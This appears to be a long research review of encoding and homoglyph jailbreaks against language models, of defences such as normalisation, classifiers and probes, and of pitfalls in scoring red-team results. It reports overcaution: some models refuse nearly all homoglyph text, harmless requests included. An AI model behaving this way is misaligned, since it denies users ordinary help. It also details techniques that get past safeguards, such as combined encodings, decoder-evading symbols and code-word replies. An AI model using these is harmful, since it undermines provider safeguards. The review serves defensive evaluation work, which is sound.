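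The same experiment shows that the explanation is incomplete. When only the request was in base64, the attack worked on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. GPT-4 refused 88% and Claude refused 97%. Encoding the request should have been enough if the models had no safety training that applied to base64, so their training evidently carried over fairly well. Encoding only the reply worked on 6% of requests with GPT-4 and 3% with Claude. The attack worked much more often when both the request and the reply were encoded.

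Wei and colleagues suggest that the opening of the reply, which the model partly decodes as it writes, affects whether the model refuses. Safety training also plausibly included very few refusals written in base64. They add that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply, but there is very little evidence for this. The percentages correspond to three successes against two for GPT-4, and none against one for Claude.

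Disguises that people can read were less effective against the models' own training. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, worked on 9% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Few replies were unclear, so the models seem to have decoded the requests and refused them. Giarrusso and colleagues group homoglyphs with visible alterations like leetspeak. Homoglyphs may likewise work better against keyword filters than against the model, though Wei and colleagues didn't test them.

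### Protection that disappears as models improve

The base64 attack worked on only 3% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, because the model couldn't read base64. It refused just 6% of the requests, and its replies to the other 91% were unclear. It also failed on a harmless test message in the same format. Its developer could not have relied on this limitation for long.

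The probability of a harmful reply is

P(harmful reply) = P(reads the request) × P(complies | reads the request)

Suppose a model can read 5% of messages in some cipher and complies with 40% of the harmful requests it reads, so the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If the next version can read 95% of the messages and is otherwise the same, the attack succeeds 38% of the time. A suite would show a sudden loss of safety, although the model is no more willing to comply.

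GPT-4's results with ROT13 suggest how this could happen. The attack worked on five of 32 requests (16%), about half the rate for base64. GPT-4 refused seven requests and gave unclear replies to the other 20. Of the 12 clear replies, five were harmful, no better than the result for base64. Twelve replies are too few for a reliable rate, and some refusals may have been reactions to the strange format. Still, much of the apparent safety came from GPT-4's failure to understand the requests. Wei and colleagues predicted that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13.

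They conclude that larger models and more data alone won't solve the problem, because a more capable model can read more kinds of input and each new kind needs safety training. Greater scale did help against some other attacks. A popular role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4. The refusals of encoded requests show that safety training can extend to unfamiliar formats to some degree.

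Developers can add encoded examples to the training data, but attackers can combine encodings with other methods. Wei and colleagues combined base64 with instructions that discouraged refusal and made the model begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase. The success rate rose from 34% to 56% on GPT-4 and from 38% to 66% on Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that combining attacks a model resists individually may work because safety training covered each one separately.

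### Normalising the characters

The simplest defence against Unicode disguises is to convert variant characters to a standard form before the filter checks them. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Whistler, 2026) describes the official methods, which rest on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters, such as Ç and a C followed by a combining cedilla, should always look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may look different, such as a fullwidth h and an ordinary h. The method called NFC standardises only canonical equivalents, while NFKC also replaces compatibility variants with their ordinary forms.

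NFKC therefore turns the fullwidth version in the table back into "hello world", and converts the bold and italic letters that Unicode provides for mathematics into ordinary ones. It doesn't change Cyrillic letters, because a Cyrillic о is a different letter from a Latin o, not a variant of it. It also leaves zero-width spaces in place. Base64 and ROT13 text stays the same too, because it uses only the 128 ASCII characters, which no form of normalisation alters.

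A filter also needs a table of look-alikes to catch homoglyphs. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, publishes one that matches about 6,565 characters to similar-looking ones, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. RubyDoc.info's *Unicode::Confusable*, the documentation for a library that uses the table, lists the steps for comparing two texts. The program normalises both, removes characters with no visible effect, replaces look-alikes using the table, and normalises again. If the results match, a person could confuse the originals. The bookshop's filter could apply these steps to both the message and the word "world", then search the converted message for the converted word.

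The order of the steps matters because the table and NFKC disagree in 31 cases, by paultendo's count. For example, the long s of old printed books, ſ, looks like an f, but NFKC turns it into an s.

The table is also incomplete. Deng and colleagues trained an image-recognition model to find characters that look alike, and it predicted 8,452 homoglyphs that the table lacked. They judged some of the predictions in a random sample to be right, so the number of missing characters is unknown. They also found that the table under-represents Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. Those gaps probably matter less for a filter that checks English words.

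A filter can also flag any word that mixes alphabets, such as "wоrld" with a Cyrillic о. The Unicode Consortium's 2023 draft standard on security mechanisms covers this detection, but it treats words written entirely in look-alikes from another alphabet as a separate problem. Deng and colleagues show a real example that a rule against mixed alphabets would not have flagged, a demonstration website whose address imitated Apple's in Cyrillic letters.

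### Decoding before classification

For base64 and simple ciphers, the provider can decode the message first and give the guard model the result. The first difficulty is recognising what to decode. The lower-case word "book" is valid base64, because it has four characters, all in the base64 alphabet, but it decodes to the letter n, a meaningless byte and a dollar sign. The decoder has to try such strings and check whether the output looks like text. It also has to repeat the process, since an attacker can encode a message twice.

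A strict decoder can also miss an encoded request. The standard requires programs to reject base64 that contains characters from outside its alphabet, but some formats allow programs to ignore them. Josefsson warns that ignored characters can defeat comparisons between strings. Someone could use the same trick against a decoder placed in front of a language model by adding a stray symbol to the encoded message. The decoder may reject the message and pass the still-encoded text to the guard model, while the language model decodes the message despite the symbol and answers.

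No decoder can try every cipher, but a sufficiently capable guard model can interpret more of them. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a weaker filter can't flag text it can't decode. This is expensive, since it suggests running a second large model alongside the first.

Anthropic has tested trained guard models on a large scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. They generated training examples from written rules about what to allow and what to block, then added paraphrases, translations and known jailbreaks. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code with the model. The classifier doesn't have to break the code, because the attacker's instructions for using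 it are a sign of an attack.

In a public competition, 405 invited red teamers could try to get a model behind an early version of these classifiers to answer ten dangerous questions. Some of them tried encodings. No submission got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. The most successful submissions mainly used harmless-sounding paraphrases and drew out very long replies, which tended to score well even when much of their content was irrelevant.

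The team then reran a sample of the red teamers' prompts with different safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. These figures cover every kind of attack, so they don't measure how well the classifiers detect encoded requests. The early version of the classifiers was far too strict for general use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic.

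A later version of Sharma and colleagues' classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to under 5% in an automated test on questions about chemical weapons. The full set of attacks included ciphers and translations, and the test used attacks built with techniques missing from the classifiers' training. Sharma and colleagues kept only prompts that had worked on a version of the model without safety training. Without this check, blocking messages that the model couldn't read anyway could have counted as a success for the classifiers. The later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and added 23.7% to computing costs.

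### Checking the reply

If a harmful answer is in plain text, an output classifier can catch it no matter how the attacker disguised the question, so attackers often ask for the answer in code too. In the bookshop example, a customer might tell the chatbot to call the gardener "teapot" and the doctor "umbrella", then ask who committed the murder. If the chatbot replies "The teapot", a classifier that reads only the reply has no basis for blocking it.

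*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) deals with this by having one classifier read the reply together with the message that prompted it, so it can work out what "teapot" means. According to the paper, this should also help when an attacker scatters fragments of a request through a message, because the model often reassembles the fragments when it starts to reply, making the attack easier to recognise.

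Evaluators face the same problem when they score an encoded reply. Sharma and colleagues had a language model convert such replies into plain English before another model graded them. If the conversion fails, the evaluation may count a harmful reply as a failed attack.

### Reading the model's internal activity

If the model can read an encoding, its internal activity should reflect what the message means, and a probe could then detect the request without decoding it. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a probe that scores the model's activity at each token and averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, the probe's verdict depends on the eight highest-scoring windows, so that a single alarming technical term has less influence.

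He and colleagues trained the probe on plain text and then tested it on five ciphers, including one that wrote letters as numbers, one that swapped neighbouring letters, and one that replaced each letter with a random one. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't read the ciphers at first, and the probe's AUC was about 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. They then fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, as an attacker might through a service that lets customers fine-tune models. They left the probe unchanged, and its AUC rose to as much as 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

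This is good evidence that the probe picks up the meaning of a message rather than its characters. It also means the probe fails mainly when the model can't read the message, in which case the attack should fail too. A separate guard model lacks this advantage because the target may be able to read encodings that the guard can't. The probe also takes little compute to run, with about 262,000 parameters against roughly 90 million for the comparison classifier.

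The remaining gap, between AUCs of 0.999 and 0.989, is larger than it looks. At 0.999 the probe ranks a harmful exchange below a harmless one about once in 1,000 comparisons, and at 0.989 about once in 87. The AUC also doesn't show how many attacks the probe would catch at a false-alarm rate low enough for everyday use. He et al. tested the ciphers on one small model that they had trained to read them, and a large model that learned base64 on its own may behave differently. Their attackers also weren't trying to fool the probe, and someone who knew about it could look for wording that keeps its score low.

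### Harm to multilingual text and code

Many of these defences also affect people who aren't hiding anything. NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. Whistler writes in the annex that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", partly because mathematicians use different styles of the same letter to mean different things. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo explains that Rust's designers chose NFC over NFKC for the names in a program for this reason. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Normalization* recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames.

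Look-alike tables cause worse damage if a provider uses them to rewrite messages. Replacing the three Cyrillic letters in the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, with their Latin look-alikes produces the English word "cop". Removing every invisible character would also break text. Persian spelling uses one to keep certain letters from joining within a word, and another joins the symbols that make up many emoji.

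Homoglyphs also appear in texts not meant as attacks. *Data interference* (2025) treats them as a problem for linguists, whose word searches can miss words written with unexpected characters. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* points out that real users' messages naturally mix scripts and encodings, which makes attacks somewhat harder to detect. A Russian programmer may write a question in Cyrillic, quote an error message in English and paste a configuration file that contains base64. A filter that blocked all mixed scripts and encoded strings would be least usable for people like this.

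Providers can avoid altering users' text by giving the guard model a cleaned copy and the language model the original. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends comparing the two versions and raising an alert when cleaning has removed invisible or control characters. It also recommends reserving the strictest rules for risky settings, such as text that ends up in program code or database queries.

This protects the text but doesn't prevent false alarms. In the cleaned copy, the Russian word for litter, "сор", still becomes "cop", and a guard model may react to an English word that the user never wrote. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' wrong refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than in ordinary traffic. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on average, but wrong refusals could likewise be much more common among users who write in several scripts or paste encoded files.

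## Scoring encoded prompts: refusal, misunderstanding and compliance

If a developer encodes the requests in a red-team suite, a near-zero attack success rate can have several causes. The model may have understood the requests and refused them, misread them and answered different questions, or refused anything written in that format, harmful or not. The low rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model resists encoded attacks.

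Suppose the bookshop's owner sends the chatbot "name the murderer" in base64 and gets a soup recipe back. This is a comprehension failure, meaning the reply is harmless because the model misread the request rather than refused it. The ending is safe only until a later version can read base64. If the chatbot had replied "I can't help with that", the owner still wouldn't know whether it had recognised the request. The owner could check by also asking "When do you open on Sunday?" in base64. If the chatbot refuses both requests, it is probably reacting to the format.

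### A separate label for misreading

Most judges return only a yes or a no, which puts a reply that misunderstood the prompt in the same category as a refusal. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) uses four labels instead: harmful compliance, safe response, comprehension failure, and indeterminate for blank or garbled replies.

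Maddula had a language model write 300 harmful requests in six categories adapted from HarmBench. A script then put each request into six other forms. Five used emoji, Cyrillic homoglyphs, leetspeak, invisible characters, or base64 with an instruction to decode the text and follow it. The sixth combined leetspeak with emoji and a few homoglyphs. Five small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, each received all 2,100 prompts once, which gave 10,500 replies. A much larger model from NVIDIA judged each reply, given the original request and the disguised version.

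| Form | Harmful compliance | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% | 0% |
| Emoji | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% | 0% |
| Invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% | 0% |
| Homoglyphs | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% | 0.47% |
| Leetspeak | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% | 0.73% |
| Leetspeak, emoji and homoglyphs | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% | 0.73% |
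| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% | 1.33% |

A suite that counted only harmful replies would report an ASR of 0.13% for base64 (two of 1,500 replies), making the models look far safer than they do on plain-text prompts. But the models misinterpreted about two-thirds of the base64 prompts. Some reported decoding the message and then answered a different question. Mistral 7B answered one request about hacking with a recipe for tomato sauce and another with instructions for folding a paper aeroplane. In leetspeak, "step-by-step" becomes "573p-by-573p", which Mistral interpreted as the dimensions of an image.

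The averages in the table depend heavily on Mistral, which complied with 91% of the plain requests and so produced 273 of the 343 harmful replies in the first row. The other four models complied with 5.8% on average. When the requests were written in homoglyphs, Mistral's rate fell to 58.67%, while the average for the other four rose slightly, to 6.4%. The six-point fall in the overall average therefore comes entirely from Mistral. Part of Mistral's fall came from misunderstanding the requests, since its comprehension failures rose from 0.33% to 18.33%.

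The results for invisible characters were different. Mistral still complied with 82.33% of the requests, but the other four models complied with only 0.9%, almost always giving a safe response instead. We can't attribute this to the characters, because the script also wrapped each request in a question beginning "How to". The script put the characters in two blocks, one on either side of the request, without splitting any words, so a keyword filter would still have matched every word. We can therefore learn little from this test about an attacker who hides a zero-width space inside a word such as "world".

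### Where the harmful replies went

Each disguised prompt comes from a plain one, so for each of the 343 harmful replies, Maddula could check how the same model answered the same request in another form.

| Form | Still harmful | Safe response | Comprehension failure | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | 278 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Invisible characters | 240 | 102 | 1 | 0 |
| Homoglyphs | 207 | 82 | 51 | 3 |
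| Leetspeak, emoji and homoglyphs | 32 | 65 | 235 | 11 |
| Leetspeak | 26 | 67 | 242 | 8 |
| Base64 | 0 | 34 | 299 | 10 |

Of the replies that were harmful in plain text, 87% became comprehension failures under base64 and only 10% became safe responses. These results don't suggest that the models would refuse the same requests in base64 if they could read it.

The homoglyph row is more encouraging because 82 harmful replies became safe, but chance accounts for some of that, since replies vary at random and Maddula ran each prompt only once. In the other direction, 46 of the 253 harmful replies to homoglyph prompts came from a model that had not given a harmful reply to the same request in plain text. A suite that tried both forms would have counted 389 successful attacks instead of the 343 found with plain text alone, though a second attempt in plain text might also have found some of the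 extra 46.

### Errors in the labels

One annotator labelled 150 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The annotator and the judge agreed on 93% of the 100 replies that Maddula had drawn evenly from the whole set. They agreed much less often on comprehension failures. The judge had given that label to 29 of the audited replies to leetspeak, base64 and combined prompts. The annotator confirmed 19 and called six safe, two harmful and two indeterminate. Maddula accepts that the comprehension failure rates for these forms may be too high.

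The two harmful replies could mean that the judge missed many more. Across these three forms, it recorded 2,048 comprehension failures and 74 harmful replies. If two in every 29 comprehension failures were really harmful, the judge would have missed about 140 harmful replies, nearly twice as many as it found. Two cases are too few for an estimate, but they make rates such as 2.40% less certain.

The study also makes an error in the opposite direction by counting a short refusal as a safe response even if the model didn't understand the message. Many of Llama 3.1 8B's safe responses to base64 prompts were probably refusals of text it couldn't read. The study scored it as responding safely to around 70% of these prompts and misreading only 27%, but Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, left it out of their base64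 test because it couldn't decode the text. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) also reports a decoding rate of 0% for it.

A separate decoding test would help settle such cases. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes one in which the model sees only the encoded text and has to write out the decoded version. Requiring an exact match would fail a model that gets one word wrong but has still understood the request. Character similarity alone is too lenient, because many requests share an opening such as "Write instructions for", and a reply with that opening can be 90% similar to the right answer while missing the harmful part. The test therefore also requires enough of the important words to match, and it flags replies that copy out a stretch of the encoded text.

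Technical faults can also look like safety. Maddula tested a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, which returned blank replies to all 300 base64 prompts. The cause was a limit on how much the model could generate. When Maddula removed the limit for a sample of prompts, every reply contained text. Maddula excluded this model from the main results. A suite with a yes-or-no judge would have reported a base64 ASR of 0%, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the fault.

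### The harm gap

Maddula sent no encoded harmless requests, so the study can't show whether a model that refused a homoglyph prompt was reacting to the request or to the odd letters. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. It sent 100 harmful requests from the existing JailbreakBench set, and the set's 100 harmless requests on matching themes, to four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model received all 200 requests both in plain text and in homoglyphs.

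The quantity of interest is the harm gap, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on matched harmless prompts in the same format:

harm gap = r(harmful) − r(harmless)

In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B answered most harmless requests, refusing only 10% of them, and refused 92% of harmful ones, for a harm gap of +0.82. When the requests were written in homoglyphs, it refused 99% of both kinds. The harm gap fell to 0.00, so a refusal no longer indicated whether a request was harmful.

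| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Harm gap | Homoglyphs: harmful refused | Homoglyphs: harmless refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | +0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | +0.81 | 91% | 30% | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | +0.79 | 93% | 48% | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | +0.37 | 91% | 63% | +0.28 |

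A suite that sends only harmful requests would measure refusal rates of 91% to 99% in homoglyphs, and a reader might conclude that the four models are about equally safe, with Llama slightly ahead. Llama's lead over Qwen is probably real, because Llama refused all seven of the requests on which the two models' verdicts differed. But the suite would miss a much larger difference on harmless requests, of which Qwen still answered 70% and Llama 1%.

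In a decoding test, the models recovered between 88% and 98% of the harmful requests written in homoglyphs, and three of them did about equally well on the harmless ones. Tülu recovered 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones, a difference too small to explain its harm gap. Llama could work out what the text said when asked to, but its refusals didn't depend on what the text said, so its result is not a simple comprehension failure.

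However, this study defines "refusal" unusually broadly. Zhang and colleagues told the judge to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was entirely irrelevant to it. They had two other models check a sample, and these attributed 63% and 49% of the judge's refusals to repetition or irrelevance. Some of the refusals in the table are therefore closer to Maddula's comprehension failure, and a 99% refusal rate doesn't mean that the model explicitly declined 99% of the requests. The main result still holds, because leaving out Llama's repetitions changed its harm gap by only 0.002.

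A report should also give the two refusal rates behind the harm gap, because the gap is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that answers everything. Mistral refused 91% of harmful requests in homoglyphs, up from 38% in plain text, yet its harm gap fell from +0.37 to +0.28, which on its own would suggest that it had become less safe. Someone worried about misuse would prefer its behaviour in homoglyphs, while someone with harmless questions would prefer its behaviour in plain text, where it refused only 1% of them. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether it is right to refuse all homoglyph text, since few ordinary users send it, but they argue that a suite should be able to distinguish a model that does so from one that recognises harmful requests.

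### The template around plain text

An encoded prompt usually includes a template that introduces the encoded text. Zhang and colleagues opened theirs with a sentence saying that the request was in homoglyphs, and Maddula's base64 prompts told the model to decode the text. The model might refuse because of this template rather than the encoded characters. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues added a control that kept the template but put the request in plain text.

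In the bookshop example, the owner would write "The following question is in code:" followed by "When do you open on Sunday?" in ordinary letters. If the chatbot answers the question on its own but refuses it after that introduction, encoding can't explain the refusal, because the question isn't encoded.

The next table gives the harm gap in all three conditions. It comes from a separate run, so some values differ slightly from those above.

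| Model | Plain text | Template, plain text | Template, homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 |

When the template's one-sentence English announcement was added but no letters were changed, Llama lost 0.67 of its harm gap, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. For Qwen, the template made almost no difference and the homoglyphs caused the whole loss. Tülu showed a weaker version of Llama's pattern. A developer who saw only the first and last columns would conclude that homoglyphs confuse Llama's judgement of harm, although most of the effect comes from the announcement.

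The control has a weakness, since the announcement is false when the text after it is plain, and a model might react to the mismatch. In their tests of base64, Wei and colleagues included a variant that sent the encoded request with no instructions around it. Running this variant as well as the control would give a developer all four combinations of text with and without encoding, each with and without a template.

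This also affects how far Zhang's result for Llama applies to Maddula's homoglyph prompts, which had no announcement, only an emoji at the end. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 2.33% of them and misread 1.33%, so nearly all of its replies were safe. It may have refused harmless homoglyph text just as often, or it may have answered much of it normally.

### Other encodings and stages of training

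Zhang and colleagues tried six more encodings, but most failed the checks. No model could read base64. With several other encodings, the models copied the encoded text into their replies so often that the refusal rates meant little. Only one of the six, which used Unicode's mathematical bold letters, passed on more than one model.

With bold letters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a harm gap of +0.18, compared with zero under homoglyphs. Qwen's gap was +0.77 and Tülu's was +0.38. Llama's total loss under homoglyphs is therefore specific to that model and encoding, as Zhang and colleagues note. The three models' refusal rates on harmful requests ranged from 44% to 86%, which weakens the idea that harmful requests alone can't distinguish models. But a ranking based on those rates would still have been wrong. Mistral would have come first because it refused 100%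 of the harmful requests, but it couldn't read the bold letters at all and refused 100% of the harmless requests too.

A suite can also miss an improvement. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each training stage, and Zhang and colleagues compared the first and last copies. Refusals of harmless homoglyph requests fell from 79% to 48%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 99% to 94%, a change of five requests that could be chance. The harm gap therefore rose from +0.20 to +0.46. A suite with only harmful requests would have recorded no change or a slight loss of safety, although the model had become much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

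In plain text, training improved the harm gap by almost the same amount, from +0.55 to +0.80, so the difference between the two formats stayed at about 0.35.

Researchers have sent models harmless text in disguise before. Wei and colleagues sent one harmless prompt with each of their attacks, to check whether the model could still answer rather than to measure refusals. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform a request and found only one that measured how often models wrongly treat harmless encoded text as unsafe. In that paper, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, the rate reached 40% for one model and cipher.

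### Why studies disagree about how well encodings work

Like Maddula, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that base64 rarely works on open models. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, they tried it on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters as a baseline for a new defence. Without the defence, base64 succeeded 0% to 1.5% of the time, and ROT13 never did. Removing the vowels from a request, which leaves it fairly easy to read, worked up to 9% of the time.

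By contrast, Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found that obfuscation worked on all seven open models they tested and was the most effective of five kinds of attack, with an average success rate of 62.3%.

| Study | Disguise | What counted as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddula | Base64 | Actionable help | 0.13% |
| Coalson and Hong | Base64 | Harmful, according to HarmBench's judge | 0–1.5%, depending on the model |
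| Orgad and colleagues | Base64 | Harmfulness score above 0.3 out of 1 | 17.8% and 20.9% on two models |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Six kinds, pooled | Harmful or partly harmful | 62.3% |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Six kinds, pooled | Harmful only | 7.1% |

The choice of models can't explain much of the difference between Maddula's results and Niloy and Rahaman's. Four models appear in both studies, and Niloy and Rahaman report rates of 56% to 72% on those four.

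Niloy and Rahaman pooled base64, ROT13, leetspeak, Pig Latin, separated words and requests in several languages, and reported a single figure for the group. A model that can't read base64 may well read Pig Latin or French, so the figure could be high even if base64 never worked. Readers can't tell from it which disguises were responsible.

Scoring seems to matter most. The last two rows of the table cover the same replies, scored by different standards. The rate is 62.3% if a reply counts whenever it contains some harmful content, even with heavy caveats or missing details, but 7.1% if only replies with usable harmful content count. The lower rate is not far from the one Maddula found for disguises that the models could partly read. The judge, Phi-4, was also one of the seven targets and saw only the first 500 characters of each reply. Niloy and Rahaman call the headline figure provisional,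 because nobody has validated the judge and a first check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

Coalson and Hong tested Qwen2.5 14B and got a base64 ASR of 1.5%. Orgad and colleagues tested the same model, and 20.9% of its replies scored above 0.3 for harmfulness. The two studies used different requests as well as different scoring, so the judge may not be the only cause of the gap. Orgad and colleagues still describe the attack's effect as limited. The model's average harmfulness score was 0.139 for base64 requests and 0.088 for plain English ones. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.112 and 0.095, a difference well within the variation between runs.

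The choice of requests can change the results considerably. Mistral 7B gave harmful replies to 91% of Maddula's plain requests but to only 46% of Niloy and Rahaman's, although the second study had the more lenient definition of harm.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* reports average success rates of 58.7% for homoglyphs and 52% to 54% for invisible characters and related tricks. These are about three times Maddula's rates for similar disguises on similar models, and the difference is hard to explain. The paper attributes its high rates to poor handling of Unicode, but without a plain-text rate for the same models and requests, it's unclear how much the disguises added, since a model like Mistral would produce high rates without any disguise.

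### How judges go wrong on encoded prompts

Judges can err in either direction. Those that look for signs of refusal tend to overstate the attack's success. Niloy and Rahaman also used a simple rule that counted any reply as a success if it had at least 50 characters and none of a list of refusal phrases. That rule would count the soup recipe as a jailbreak. The list also contained only straight apostrophes, so the rule missed "I can’t" with a curly one, and at least 80 of the 472 recorded successes were refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rule gave an ASR of 40.8% across all five kinds of attack, compared with 18.4% for the model judge.

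A language model used as a judge can make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues gave a yes-or-no jailbreak judge the four models' replies to harmless plain requests, where no attack could have succeeded. The judge reported a jailbreak in 61% to 70% of the replies. They concluded that it was only detecting the absence of a refusal, and they reported no attack success rates.

The same weakness may explain an odd result in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*. Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the base64 requests, but the attack succeeded 16% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B decoded none of the ROT13 requests, but that attack succeeded 28% of the time. A model can't carry out a request it can't read, except by chance, so either the decoding test was too strict or the judge counted some unrelated replies as successes.

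False alarms do the most damage when real successes are rare. If p is the true share of harmful replies, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

reported ASR = s·p + f·(1 − p)

In an invented example, 1% of attacks succeed (p), and the judge detects 90% of those successes (s) but wrongly flags 5% of the failures (f). The reported ASR is then 5.9%, and more than four-fifths of it comes from false positives. *H4RM3L* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) builds new attacks by combining text transformations. Of the replies that its judge called harmful, 72% were harmful according to a human consensus on 122 replies. That accuracy might be enough for attacks that usually work, but not for measuring whether base64 works 0% or 2% of the time.

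Repeated text causes the opposite error. Models often respond to an encoded prompt by copying it out. Zhang and colleagues gave their refusal judge 1,500 "replies" that contained only the encoded request, and it labeled every one a refusal, because they had told it to treat repetition that way. As a result, a confused model is scored as cautious. They now recalculate the harm gap without such replies and discard the result if it changes too much.

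### Replies that are encoded too

The models in Maddula's study could reply in plain text. Wei and colleagues' base64 attack worked much better on GPT-4 when they also asked for an encoded reply, so a suite that only encodes its requests leaves out the more effective version, though including it makes the replies harder to judge.

Suppose a customer asks the bookshop chatbot to answer in ROT13, and it replies "gur tneqrare", which decodes to "the gardener" and gives away the ending. A judge that hasn't been told about the cipher sees two meaningless words and will probably record a garbled reply or a misunderstanding. The suite then counts the leak as a successful defence.

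The judge therefore needs to know the decoding rule. A judge model may make mistakes when decoding base64 or ROT13, so it is safer to have a script decode the reply and give the judge the result along with the original request. If the attacker invented the code, as when "teapot" stands for the gardener, the script needs the word list from the prompt. HarmBench's standard judge requires recognisable English, so it would probably mark most encoded replies as failures.

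The target writes base64 one token at a time and can make errors, so part of its reply may be unreadable even after decoding. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) told its human raters to decode base64 replies before grading them, on the assumption that an attacker who had asked for base64 would do the same. It told them to mark a reply down heavily if it was still unreadable, since the attacker would have gained nothing. A suite should record these cases separately from refusals, because the model did try to comply.

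### Larger models

Most models in these studies are small, and success rates are low mainly because they can't read base64. Larger models read it much better. The table shows how often, in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, three models from 2024 decoded base64 requests and how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | Decoded | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 16% |
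| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% |

The success rates may be too high, as the first row suggests. If they are roughly right for the larger models, Llama 3.1 70B complied with over half of the requests it could read, and GPT-4o complied with a tenth of those it could read. The attack was possible on both models because they could read the encoded requests, but how often it worked depended on their safety training.

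Results from small models therefore don't establish how frontier models behave. A success rate of 0.13% among models that can't read base64 doesn't show that a model that can read it would resist the same attack. Llama refuses all homoglyph text, but larger models, which have different safety training, may not. Maddula and Zhang et al. both limit their conclusions to small open models. The four labels and the harmless controls would work just as well on a frontier model, where comprehension failures should be rarer and the split between refusal and compliance easier to see.

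## Single-turn and multi-turn results for frontier models

Small open models are convenient for research, but the best-known chatbots run on larger, closed models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells networking equipment and security software.

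### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Every model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total. For the multi-turn test, Cisco's team ran 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 attacks, or about 97 conversations and 466 attacks per model. The attacker could change its approach after each reply. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* lists the attacker's five main strategies: role-play, ambiguous context, rewording after a refusal, breaking up the information, and Crescendo-style escalation.

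The multi-turn ASR is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. Each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack could be considerably higher.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
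| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

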